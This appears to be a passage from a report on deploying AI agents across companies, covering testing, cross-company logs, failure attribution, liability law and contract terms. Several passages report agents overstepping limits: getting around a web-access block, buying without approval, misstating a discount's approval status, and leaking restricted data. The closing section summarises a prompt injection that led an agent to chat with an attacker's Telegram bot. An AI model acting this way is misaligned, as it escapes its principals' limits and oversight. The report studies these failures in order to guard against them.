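A company should repeat the tests when any party changes its model, instructions, tools or permissions, because a good result with one model does not guarantee a good result with the next. In the sepsis task, Shen and colleagues found almost no gap between teams and single agents with Opus 4.5, but Srinivasan and colleagues later found gaps of 35 and 36 percentage points with its successors, Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The two studies organised their teams differently, so the new models may not be the only cause.

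The buyer may not notice when the seller changes its model. A contract can require the seller to announce such changes, and the buyer can send the same few requests to the seller's test address every week and investigate if the answers change. An agent's surroundings can also change after testing. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that passes its tests in a market with a handful of other agents and faces dozens six months later.

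### When to stop a deployment

Some results should stop a deployment even if the average score is good:

- **An agent breaks a firm limit.** If it reveals the spending limit or buys without approval in even one run, the company should withhold the information or enforce the limit in software, then test again.
- **An agent succeeds by a forbidden route.** An agent that gets around a block on web access may get around other blocks as well.
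- **The worst runs would cause a loss that the company could not absorb or reverse.**
- **Nobody can stop the agents in a drill.** The drill should include any agents that they started themselves.
- **Human reviewers miss planted errors.** Reid and colleagues recommend slipping known mistakes into the queue for approval. If reviewers approve a $20,300 order against a $20,000 limit, the company cannot count on them as a safeguard.
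- **The baseline does the job as well for less money.**

If a seller allows no tests and gives no notice of changes, that is also a reason not to let an agent commit money. The buyer's agent could still collect the seller's quotes, and an employee could check the terms and place the order.

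## Tracing a failure across several companies

Suppose all the agents pass their tests and the buyer's agent pays for twelve servers, but only eight arrive. To correct the problem, the buyer needs to know which step caused the shortage. It also needs to know under whose authority that step was taken. Reid and colleagues call these causal attribution and principal attribution, and they can identify different companies. For example, the freight agent might book a truck for the wrong day, using authority that the buyer's manager had granted and the buyer's agent had passed on. The freight company's software caused the delay, but it made the booking on the buyer's behalf. Who pays for the wasted truck is a separate question of contracts and law.

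### Three complete logs with nothing between them

Every company involved in the order could keep a complete log and still be unable to explain the shortage. The buyer's log shows a request for twelve servers, an offer of twelve and a payment. The seller's shows a stock reading, an offer and a sale. The freight company's shows that a truck collected eight. But the buyer filed the order as 7731, the seller as S-209 and the freight company as F-88, and none of the logs refers to entries in the others. Timestamps help only a little, because the companies' clocks may differ by more than the time the agents take to negotiate. Reid and colleagues call this kind of failure a broken attribution chain.

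Valid logins at every step do not guarantee that an action can be traced to a task that a person authorised. Surapani and colleagues consider an untraceable action by agents with genuine identities more dangerous than one without credentials, because it passes every formal check. The A2-Failures catalogue includes this problem as failure G5, lineage discontinuity, in which the final record lacks the history needed to trace the action. Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that the protocol itself has to keep track of that history.

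Agents do not reliably preserve the history themselves. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) required every agent in a chain to report where its task came from, but the complete history survived in only 178 of 840 test delegations (21 per cent). Having the harness log this information is safer, because ordinary software can copy an identifier without error.

### Joining the records

The companies first need one identifier for the whole order, which each copies into every related log entry. A2A gives each task an identifier, but the buyer's request for a quote and its request for a truck are separate tasks. The sample log entry in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore includes one identifier for the overall workflow and another for the task that made the call. An investigator could follow the calls back from the haulier's loading slot to the buyer's original request.

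Each entry also has to name the agent and its principal in a form that other companies can check. Anita Srinivasan (2026), in a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, would have it name the agent's developer too. An agent may choose other agents while it runs, so a deployer may not know whose agents took part.

The log entry should also include the agent's permissions. *SARC* (2026) warns that a summary such as "the agent decided X" hides whether the agent acted on its own or under delegated authority. An example in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) records both the authority requested and the authority granted. One agent asked for another to be allowed to pay a refund of up to 5,000 rupees. The check rejected the request because the first agent had no right to make payments itself, and a log of only successful actions would have omitted the attempt.

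Finally, each company signs its own entries and links them so that later changes are visible. The fingerprint of entry *n* is

*h*ₙ = *H*(*r*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

where *r*ₙ is the text of the entry, *h*ₙ₋₁ is the fingerprint of the entry before it, and *H* is a hash function, which turns any text into a short code. If the seller edits an old entry, its fingerprint changes, and so do all the later ones. The seller could hide the edit by recalculating its whole log. To prevent this, it sends its latest fingerprint to the buyer with each message, and the buyer stores it. Any rewritten log would then contradict a copy that the seller does not control.

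The signature proves that the seller committed to this account, so the seller cannot easily give a different one later. As Reid and colleagues point out, it does not prove that the event happened. The seller can also leave an entry out. The buyer would notice a missing offer, because it received the message, but not a missing stock reading from inside the seller's systems.

### Finding the missing servers

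Here is a joined record of the order, shortened to five entries. All of them carry the identifier 7731.

| Entry | Time | Signed by | What the agent did | What it relied on | Permission used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9:02 | Buyer | Asked for twelve servers | The purchasing manager's instruction | Order servers for up to $20,000 |
| 2 | 9:03 | Seller | Read a stock list that showed twelve servers | A copy of the inventory from 6 p.m. the day before | Read the inventory |
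| 3 | 9:04 | Seller | Offered twelve servers "in stock" for $19,400 | Entry 2 | Quote prices and reserve stock |
| 4 | 9:06 | Buyer | Accepted and paid | Entries 1 and 3 | Order servers for up to $20,000 |
| 5 | 14:30 | Freight company | Collected eight servers | Entry 4 and the warehouse's release note | Collect this order |

Entry 5 shows that the truck left with eight servers, so none disappeared on the road. The payment in entry 4 matches the offer and is within the limit, so the buyer's agent acted within the authority the manager had given it. Entry 2 is accurate, because the copy did show twelve. The fault is in entry 3. The seller's agent had the authority to make the offer, but it presented a 15-hour-old figure as current stock and did not reserve the servers, although it had permission to reserve them.

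The buyer still has to trust the seller about entry 2, but it can now ask for the inventory system's record of overnight sales.

Investigators who agree on all five entries may still disagree about the cause. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) looks for the earliest error whose correction would have made the task succeed, which is entry 3. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead places the failure where a later agent missed the error, if that agent was responsible for catching it. Under this second rule, if the buyer had told its agent to get a reservation number before paying, the failure would be in entry 4, and the blame would move from the seller to the buyer. Companies should agree on one of these rules before anything goes wrong, because afterwards each will prefer the rule that clears it.

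Links between log entries can make it much easier to identify the agent responsible for a failure. *Agent-Canary-Mas* (Liu, Gai and colleagues, 2026) simulated tasks in which one agent misused its role, for example by describing itself so that a coordinator would choose it as the source of a payment approval. A model then tried to identify the responsible agent from two versions of each run's records. With the logs that A2A and two other protocols produce by themselves, its F1 score, which falls when it accuses innocent agents or misses guilty ones, was 29.7 per cent. With added links showing which agent was chosen, what it delivered, who relied on it and what changed, the score was 95.5 per cent. The researchers ran every agent, used one model for all the agents in a run, and could collect everyone's records, so the higher score is closer to what companies could achieve if they all shared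 their full records.

### How well software finds the faulty step

A real order may produce thousands of entries, so researchers have tried to automate the search. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues released Who&When, a benchmark of failures from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, experts had marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the best method at the time identified the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases but the right step in only 14.2 per cent.

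Newer methods do better. Guo and colleagues check whether the receiving agent in a handoff used its source faithfully. In one of their examples, a program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) maps which steps in the log influenced which, and a second agent checks the method's conclusions against the log. Chen and colleagues built TraceElephant, a set of 220 failures with full records, and their method can rerun the system from a suspect step. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a small program to rank the steps by their wording.

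| Failures | How they arose | Method | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, agent teams assembled by an algorithm | Naturally | *Adaptive Influence Graphs* | 55.2% |
| The same | Naturally | Guo and colleagues | 54.0% |
| Who&When, a team designed by people | Naturally | Guo and colleagues | 31.0% |
| TraceElephant | Naturally | Chen and colleagues | 33.3% |
| TraceElephant | Naturally | Duan and colleagues | 27.1% |
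| Who&When Pro | Researchers planted an error | Duan and colleagues | 90.9% |

The last result mostly reflects the kind of failure tested, rather than a breakthrough. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro was built by inserting errors into successful runs and keeping the runs that then failed. This gives a definite right answer, but it can also leave traces. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) found that a simple classifier could locate 95 to 100 per cent of the planted errors in two of the benchmark's systems by reading the reasoning of one step at a time, without comparing it with the rest of the run. In one of those systems, the recorded reasoning stopped after the error. Models trained on that system's labels lost 31 to 99 percentage points of accuracy when the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps.

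A company choosing such a tool should therefore look at its results on natural failures. Even on these, the 33.3 per cent that Chen and colleagues reported came from a method that was given the correct answer to the task. Without the answer, the figure fell to 27.6 per cent. The experts who labelled TraceElephant did not always agree on which step caused a failure. A tool with this accuracy can suggest where an investigator should start reading, but it is wrong too often to decide which company was at fault.

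None of these tests used agents and logs from separate organisations, though *Audit Without Verification* (2026) simulated company boundaries. With three companies in a chain, agents running a GPT model correctly attributed 13.4 per cent of the faults that began in their own company and 44.3 per cent of those that began elsewhere. The difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for how far each agent was from the fault, so it is not evidence that the agents were excusing their own company. Without any company boundary, accuracy still ranged from 5.4 to 97.7 per cent depending on where the researchers had planted the fault. Real companies have money and reputations to protect, so the result does not justify letting a seller's agent investigate the seller.

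### Constraints lost inside one company

A company that controls every agent can find the fault, change the workflow and run it again. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *EAIR* in October. They simulated five workflows inside a single business, gave each agent its own role, information and permissions, and tested ten models in 1,158 runs.

| Workflow | What went wrong | Runs affected |
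|---|---|---|
| Service agents compensate a customer | Each payment was within the agent's limit, but the total exceeded the company's cap | 47 of 60 |
| A reviewer investigates an incident | The reviewer wrongly blamed a supplier, as a powerful executive had done | 24 of 120 |
| Agents pass on a request for a discount | The final email misstated whether the discount had been approved or submitted for approval | 38 of 150 |
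| A specialist answers a request for information | Restricted information reached someone who was not allowed to see it | 70 of 90 |
| Agents choose a contract reviewer | The contract went to a reviewer without the necessary policy | 149 of 240 |

In one discount run, a finance manager personally leaned towards supporting an 18 per cent discount, but the pricing committee had not approved it. A summary left out the lack of approval, the sales database then recorded the request as reviewed, and the customer received an email stating that the discount was approved. Such changes most often began in the database's status field. Later steps caught 60 of 96 handoff errors before they reached the customer. In the restricted-information workflow, the specialist could have asked what the requester was allowed to see, but never did in the 90 runs.

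The researchers then used one model to diagnose failures, another to change the workflow and a third to review the change. To stop the leaks, for example, the repaired workflow passed on the requester's permissions with the request. The original failures recurred in only 3 of 100 new runs, all in the discount workflow. The size of the improvement is uncertain because these retests used one model setup instead of ten. New audits also reported 30 other findings.

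The diagnosing model had to cite the log entries behind each finding. In a test on 100 records, 80 of its 81 findings cited steps that existed, compared with 42 of 87 when the same model wrote free text. A buyer can ask for such citations in a seller's incident report, but cannot repair the seller's workflow or rerun it to check that the fault is gone.

### Keeping records confidential

Investigators need much of the information that companies want to hide. In one of Chen and colleagues' comparisons, a method with full records correctly identified the agent responsible for a failure in 66 per cent of cases and the step responsible in 30 per cent. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, those figures fell to 54 and 17 per cent. In the server order, the inputs to the seller's agent include the seller's lowest price and perhaps other customers' orders.

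Instead of pooling everything, the companies can share only the order's identifier, the agent, its principal, the kind of action, the permission and a fingerprint of the full text for each step. Each company keeps its own full text. In a dispute, the seller can show entry 2 to an independent investigator, who recalculates the fingerprint to confirm that the text is original. As in selective disclosure, the fingerprint should also cover a secret random number, so that the buyer cannot find a price by testing guesses.

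This depends on the seller still having the text and being willing to show it. A contract can set how long companies must keep their records and can treat a missing entry as evidence against the company that should have kept it. If the logs are missing, reconstructing them afterwards is a poor substitute. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a method for working out which agent wrote each part of a text without them. With all identity information removed, the method identified agents correctly in only 22 to 24 per cent of cases, although the alternatives were correct in at most 4 per cent.

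### Telling the other companies

Good records help a company only if it knows to check them. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government heard about it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

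A delay of two months or more matters even when the first breach does little harm. Until a system's operator learns of the breach, it cannot fix the weakness or check whether anyone else has exploited it. If the operator deletes detailed logs after 30 days, much of the evidence will be gone by the time the warning arrives.

Finding the cause of a failure can take weeks, so the companies in the server order could agree to send two notices. Within a day of discovering a problem, a company would tell those affected which order and system were involved and whether it had stopped the agent, and would ask them to preserve their logs. It would send the cause and the supporting log entries later. The first notice should go only to the companies that need to act, because some early warnings will be false alarms and a warning can reveal a weakness before anyone has fixed it.

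Joined records also help a company work out whom to warn. Once the seller finds that its agent used an old copy of the inventory, it can search for every other offer based on that copy and contact the buyers before their trucks arrive.

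## Deciding who pays for harm

The joined record of the server order points to the seller's agent, which offered twelve servers using a 15-hour-old stock list. The buyer paid for twelve and received eight, so it is missing about $6,500 worth of servers. Suppose it also spends $3,000 renting cloud servers while it waits. Knowing which agent made the mistake does not settle who owes the buyer this $9,500, because several companies and people are involved with that agent.

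The table shows how four areas of law would usually treat them. The details differ between countries.

| Party | Contract | Negligence | Agency law | Product liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Owes duties to the agent developer, not the buyer | Possible if it ignored a known fault, but hard to link to one order | Not normally the principal | May count as the maker of a component |
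| Agent developer | Owes duties to the seller under its licence | Possible for careless design or testing | Not normally the principal | Manufacturer |
| Deployer (the seller) | Owes the buyer twelve servers | Possible for careless set-up or old data | Must honour deals its agent appeared to have authority to make | Manufacturer if it built or substantially modified the agent |
| User | An employee usually acts for the employer, while a consumer owes payment personally | Possible for careless instructions | Principal if the agent acts for the user personally | More likely to claim than to pay |
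| Platform operator | Owes what its terms of service promise | Possible if it vets sellers carelessly | Principal only if it trades in its own name | Sometimes treated like a distributor in consumer sales |

Contract law gives the buyer its simplest claim. The seller promised twelve servers and delivered eight, and the buyer does not have to prove that anyone was careless. The seller is bound even though no employee approved the offer, because the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, allows two electronic agents to form a contract without a person reviewing the terms. The buyer should therefore recover the $6,500. It can recover the $3,000 only if the seller could have foreseen the rental and the contract does not exclude such losses.

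The seller may then try to recover its loss from the cloud vendor that built its agent. Software vendors commonly cap their liability at the fees a customer has paid. If the seller pays $200 a month and the cap is one year's fees, it can recover at most $2,400 and has to bear the other $7,100 itself.

A negligence claim requires proof that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the loss. The buyer could in principle bring one against the vendor even without a contract between them, but common-law courts often reject such claims when the loss is purely financial. They make an exception for some careless statements that another person relied on. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible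 for its own actions.

Agency law governs when one person's acts bind another. An AI agent is not an agent in this legal sense, because a legal agent has to be a person, but courts can reach a similar result by treating the software as its deployer's tool. If a company leads others to reasonably believe that its representative may make a deal, it usually has to honour the deal, even if the representative broke a private limit. A buyer whose AI agent overspends would therefore probably still owe the seller, unless the seller could see the limit, for example in the agent's token.

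Product liability makes the manufacturer of a defective product pay without proof of carelessness, but it mainly covers injuries and damage to consumers' property. The foundation that maintains A2A is the least likely to pay under any of these rules, because it publishes a message format and takes no part in the order.

### When every agent contributes

Responsibility for the misunderstanding over the $900 delivery charge is harder to assign, because either the seller's or the buyer's agent could have prevented it by confirming what the price included.

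Anita Srinivasan argues that courts' rules for shared fault are hard to apply when agents from several companies interact. Rules on defective components assume that somebody chose the components in advance, but an agent may choose other agents while it runs. An employer's liability for its employees depends on a principal having authorised the action, and authority may be unclear after several delegations. To divide damages among several wrongdoers, a court needs a record of the exchanges between the agents, and it often won't have one.

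The lack of records seems the most serious of these problems, because no legal rule would let a court work out which agent changed a figure if nobody recorded the change. For helpers chosen during a job, courts could follow existing practice. A building contractor is responsible to its customer for the work of subcontractors that the customer has never heard of, and a court could treat a company that lets its agent delegate in the same way.

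Even after a court has divided the fault among several companies, one of them may be unable to pay. Suppose three companies cause a $10,000 loss, their shares are 60, 30 and 10 per cent, and the company with the largest share is bankrupt. Under proportionate liability, each company owes only its own share, so the injured party gets $4,000. Under joint and several liability, the injured party can collect the full $10,000 from either solvent company, which must then try to recover the others' shares. The solvent companies, rather than the injured party, bear the bankrupt company's $6,000 share.

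### Why splitting a loss weakens care

How companies divide a loss also affects how hard they try to prevent it. The economist Bengt Holmström analysed this problem in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) for people who produce a joint result when nobody can observe their individual contributions.

Suppose two developers' agents work together, and the joint expected loss is $30 without any checks. Each developer can spend $6 on a check that cuts this loss by $10, so both checks are worth making.

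| Checks made | Joint expected loss | Each developer's cost if they split the loss equally | Each developer's cost if each bears the whole loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30 | $15 | $30 |
| One | $20 | $16 for the one that checks, $10 for the other | $26 for the one that checks, $20 for the other |
| Both | $10 | $11 | $16 |

With an equal split, a developer's own check saves it only $5, less than the check costs, whatever the other developer does. So neither checks, and each expects to lose $15, although each would expect to lose only $11 if both checked. An uneven split can't get both to check either, because a developer gains from checking only if it bears more than 60 per cent of the loss.

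The problem grows with the number of companies. If *n* companies split a loss equally, a check that costs *c* and saves *b* in total is worthwhile to the company making it only when

*b*/*n* > *c*

With three companies, as in the server order, each would gain only $3.33 from the check, which costs $6. Holmström proved more generally that, under his assumptions, if only the joint outcome is visible, no way of dividing it among the team, with nothing added or withheld, gives every member the right incentive.

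If each developer must bear the whole loss, checking saves it the full $10, so both developers check. But together they pay $20 for an expected loss of $10, and the extra $10 must go to someone other than the developers or the injured party. If the developers split it equally, each would again bear only half of any loss. If the injured party received it, that party would profit from failures and have less reason to avoid them.

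The outsider could be a public compensation fund. A marketplace could also collect the money, but it would then earn more when its members' agents failed. Companies cannot easily set up this arrangement by contract, because common-law courts often refuse to enforce penalties far above the likely loss.

When the companies can trace what each one contributed, they no longer need an outsider. If the records show that one developer skipped its check, that developer can pay for the extra loss. Skipping the check then has an expected cost of $10, compared with $6 for making it, and the total payments never exceed the harm.

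The records have to be fairly reliable for this to work. If a skipped check is discovered with probability *q*, and the developer otherwise pays nothing, it will check only when 10*q* > 6, or when *q* is above 60 per cent. Automated tracing tools do not reach that level on naturally occurring failures, so companies should log each check when they make it.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) updates EU product law for software. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that the directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after that date. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. The preamble treats a substantial software update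 as a new release, so such an update could bring an older agent under the new rules.

Under the Directive, software is a product whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and the developer of an AI system is a manufacturer. Only people, not companies, can claim compensation. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not property used only for work, data used for work, or purely financial loss. The Directive therefore does not cover the buyer's $9,500.

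Suppose instead that a defective scheduling agent sends two trucks to the same loading bay and one of them injures a warehouse worker. The worker could claim compensation from the agent's developer without proving that the developer was careless. If the defect was in a component the developer had built into the agent, such as the language model, the worker could also claim from the component's manufacturer.

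Liability is less clear when two separate agents connect through A2A. A manufacturer is liable for a connected component only if the connection was within its control, for example because it consented to it. Merely making a connection possible does not count as consent, so supporting A2A would probably not make one developer liable for a defect in another developer's agent.

However, a court must also consider how other products could foreseeably affect the one in question. If the scheduling agent obeys any message from a passing truck's agent, a court could find the scheduling agent defective. The Directive thus gives developers a reason to prepare for other developers' faulty agents, even when they are not liable for those agents' defects.

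The rules on evidence could help an injured person who faces several companies. Once the person presents a plausible claim, a court can order a developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the developer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. Under the preamble, the same presumption should apply when a product lacks logging that the law requires.

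A court must also presume that there was a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. According to the European Parliament and Council, a claimant in a case about an AI system does not have to explain how the system works to benefit from this rule.

The Directive exempts free, open-source software developed or supplied outside any commercial activity. But a company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for any defects that software causes. The exemption therefore protects volunteers who publish an agent more than it protects a firm that sells a service based on that agent.

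### The EU AI Act and California's AB 316

The EU AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI and lets authorities fine companies that break it, but it does not give an injured person a separate right to compensation. Its main supply-chain duties concern high-risk systems, such as software that selects job applicants, so they would probably not apply to an agent that buys servers.

Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its AI components to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. A company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, takes on the provider's duties. Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

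The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. A company should check the current text for the date that applies to its system.

Srinivasan identifies a gap in the Act's division between providers and deployers. If an agent calls another provider's tool while running, responsibility spreads across several companies, and none of them can see the whole chain. A written agreement with known suppliers cannot cover a supplier the agent finds on its own.

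Under California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still raise other defences, such as that someone else shared the fault. In the server order, the seller could not argue that its agent acted autonomously, but it could argue that the buyer's agent should have asked for a reservation number.

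Srinivasan objects that AB 316 does not specify which company loses the defence when several companies' agents interact. The wording seems to cover all of them, since each developed or used an agent. More importantly, the statute does not say how to divide the damages between them.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the companies dispute whether a user's permission is enough for an agent to enter a platform that objects. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser whose assistant can shop in a user's Amazon account. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products had no permission to use the store. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block it. In November 2025, Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US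 anti-hacking law, and a similar California law.

In March 2026, a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. The judge found strong evidence that Perplexity entered the accounts with users' permission but without Amazon's, Courthouse News reported. On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for much of the western United States, lifted the order.

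Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), also from a law firm, explains why the assistant's design mattered. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers return instructions, but only the user's computer communicates with Amazon. The court therefore concluded that the user, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's systems. McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) quotes the court's description of the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

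The ruling is narrow. It assessed only Amazon's chance of success on the evidence so far. The court left open claims based on contract and tort, the area of law that includes negligence. It also noted that the result might differ for a more independent agent, or for one whose developer's servers contact the website directly. Many business agents run on a vendor's servers, so the second exception could well apply to the buyer's procurement agent.

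Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but the court left it in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

Amazon then turned to contract law, filing an amended complaint against Perplexity on 21 September (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The August ruling depended on how the assistant communicates, so new technical evidence could matter a great deal.

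The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Meta's assistant, Muse. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had accepted. Amazon said Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the assistant could not see passwords or payment methods.

As of late September, a user's permission gave the developer of an agent like Comet some protection from an anti-hacking claim, but it did not oblige Amazon to admit the agent. The user may also be at risk. The Ninth Circuit noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms for users, and the law professor Eric Goldman, in comments on McCarthy's post, asks whether Amazon could now sue users. If the hardware seller's terms banned agents, an employee's valid login might not protect the buyer.

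### Is existing law enough?

In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996), the US judge Frank Easterbrook made the well-known argument that general legal rules usually suit a new technology better than a special body of law. He also argued that lawmakers should make rights clear so that people can bargain over them. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin apply general legal principles to AI in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They would hold the people and companies behind AI systems to objective standards such as reasonable care, which do not depend on what a machine intended.

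This approach works well for the missing servers. The buyer knows the seller, has a contract and can point to a false statement about stock. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* shows that a tribunal can hold a company responsible for its software without a new statute. But a lawsuit over the extra $900 for delivery would cost far more than it could recover. Contracts bind only the companies that sign them, so they do little for an injured worker or for a buyer whose agent has dealt with an unknown haulier.

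Srinivasan argues for new rules requiring companies to record every handoff between agents and make each agent traceable to a developer. Legislators would also decide how to divide liability when agents from several companies combine without a person having chosen them. They could make all the developers jointly liable, hold each liable according to its fault, or presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless that developer proves otherwise.

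Mandatory record-keeping has the strongest case, because every way of dividing fault depends on evidence, and a company that expects to be at fault has little reason to keep that evidence voluntarily. Contracts can also require records, but only from the companies that sign them. The main drawbacks are the storage needed and the risk of exposing confidential information. Companies can reduce that risk by sharing cryptographic hashes of the entries instead of the full entries.

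Joint liability would protect people who cannot identify the company at fault or whose main defendant is bankrupt. But it would not by itself give companies the right incentives. If the companies later split the damages equally, each gains only $5 from its check, as in Holmström's example. Joint liability could also expose a small developer to a loss many times larger than its contribution, which might make it refuse to connect to agents it does not know.

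Presuming that the coordinating agent's developer is liable would give an injured person one clear defendant. In the server order, though, it could make the buyer's software vendor liable for the seller's outdated stock list. The vendor would need the seller's records to clear itself, so the presumption makes little sense unless logging is mandatory. In Holmström's example, the presumption would also give one developer a strong reason to check and the other none, unless the first could recover from the second any damages it paid, or refuse to connect until the second had checked.

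Existing law therefore seems adequate for most disputes between companies that have signed a contract and kept good records. The case for new rules is stronger where agents harm outsiders or bring in unknown companies. Legislators have little experience to guide them in choosing a fixed division of damages. The Ninth Circuit found "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for AI agents. Goldman expects courts that examine each agent's design to produce inconsistent results and high legal costs. That is a reason to clarify the rules after further cases have shown who should be responsible.

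### What insurance can add

A company may owe damages that it cannot pay. In 2020, the European Parliament recommended requiring operators of high-risk AI systems to carry liability insurance. This would protect injured people if the insured company went bankrupt, and spread a rare, large loss over many premiums.

Insurance can also make companies less careful. If an insurer covers the whole loss for a fixed premium, a developer gains nothing from the $6 check. The insurer can restore the incentive by cutting the premium by more than $6 for developers that prove they checked, or by leaving part of each loss uninsured, but both methods require reliable records.

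Agents that use the same model may all fail after one faulty update, so an insurer could face thousands of claims at once. Insurers may limit their cover because of this risk. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A company should therefore check whether its general liability policy covers its agents.

### Clauses for a contract between deployers

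The buyer and the seller can settle many of these questions before their agents place an order. The amounts and time limits below are examples, and a lawyer would have to adapt the terms to local law.

| Clause | Possible term for the server order |
|---|---|
| Authority | The buyer must honour orders from its agent up to $20,000, including delivery. Larger orders need approval from a named person |
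| Access | The buyer's agent may use the seller's ordering system if it identifies itself and its principal |
| Definitions | "Price" includes delivery, and "delivery date" means arrival at the buyer's dock. If the two copies of an order differ, no order exists until a person at each company confirms it |
| Cancellation | Either company may cancel within 24 hours because of an agent's error, but must pay the other's costs up to $500 |
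| Other agents | Each company answers for every agent that its own agent brings in |
| Checks | The seller reserves the stock before it makes an offer. The buyer gets the reservation number before it pays |
| Records | Each company keeps signed logs for two years and shows relevant entries to an independent investigator. A missing entry counts against the company that should have kept it |
| Fault | A company that skips a required check pays for the loss that the check would have prevented. If nobody skipped one, the company whose agent made the earliest error pays |
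| Liability limit | Neither company owes more than $50,000 per order, except for fraud, injury or a breach of confidentiality |
| Insurance | Each company has cover up to the liability limit that does not exclude AI agents |
| Notice | Each company announces changes to its agent's model or permissions in advance, and reports an incident within one day |
| Disputes | One person from each company tries to settle the dispute within five working days. After that, a named arbitrator decides under an agreed national law |

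If both companies skip a required check, as they did with the missing servers, the contract also needs to divide the loss between them. The seller could pay for the missing stock because it made the false offer, and the buyer could cover its own $3,000 rental cost because it paid without a reservation number. Both companies would then have a reason to check, and together they would pay no more than the loss.

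Each deployer should also negotiate matching terms with its own vendor. If the seller can owe the buyer $50,000 but can recover only $2,400 from the vendor that built its agent, the seller has to insure or absorb the remaining $47,600. The contract should require the vendor to keep and disclose the logs that the seller has promised to the buyer, because the seller may not have access to them.

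## Proposed rules and institutions for agents from many developers

Negotiating a separate contract with every possible counterparty would cost more than many orders are worth. Researchers and governments have therefore proposed arrangements that would cover many companies. A marketplace, an industry group, a voluntary network of shared services or a government could run them. Most are untested for agents, though many copy institutions that already work for people.

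### A marketplace with entry rules

Companies that join a marketplace accept its rules in return for access to the other members. Reid and colleagues separate the agreement that binds the companies from the software that carries the agents' messages and can enforce part of the agreement. A marketplace for server hardware could combine their proposals like this:

1. The marketplace verifies each company and links every agent to the company behind it.
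2. New agents take part in a joint test before they may trade.
3. Orders use a fixed form in which each field has an agreed meaning, so "total price" always includes delivery.
4. Both agents submit the final terms separately, and the software rejects the deal if they differ.
5. Each company then has 24 hours to cancel.
6. A named arbitrator settles disputes, using kinds of evidence that the agreement lists in advance.

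The marketplace also has records that no single member has. If five sellers' agents raise their prices together, each seller's log contains only its own agent's decisions, but the marketplace can see the pattern and suspend the agents. It may be slow to suspend them if it earns a percentage of every sale.

A marketplace can also ration shared resources. Reid and colleagues describe GovSim, simulations in which language models shared a renewable resource such as a fishery or a pasture. With neutral instructions, the models usually exhausted it quickly, although a sustainable strategy was available. The political economist Elinor Ostrom found that human communities can avoid this when they monitor use, enforce quotas and increase the penalty for repeat offences. At the loading dock, a freight company whose agent books more slots than it needs could get a warning, then lose a day's bookings,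 and finally lose its membership.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that customers' right to cancel orders makes demand harder for merchants to predict. Like insurance, this protection may also make companies less careful, so the paper suggests charging companies a premium or a share of each loss.

The rules stop working when an agent leaves the marketplace. Reid and colleagues cite a demonstration by the security firm Zenity Labs, which used a prompt injection to make an OpenClaw agent open a new chat connection. The agent then answered messages from an attacker's bot on Telegram. A seller's agent could similarly offer the buyer's agent a discount for finishing the deal by direct message, where there is no cancellation period or arbitrator. The buyer can prevent this by letting its agent connect only to approved services.

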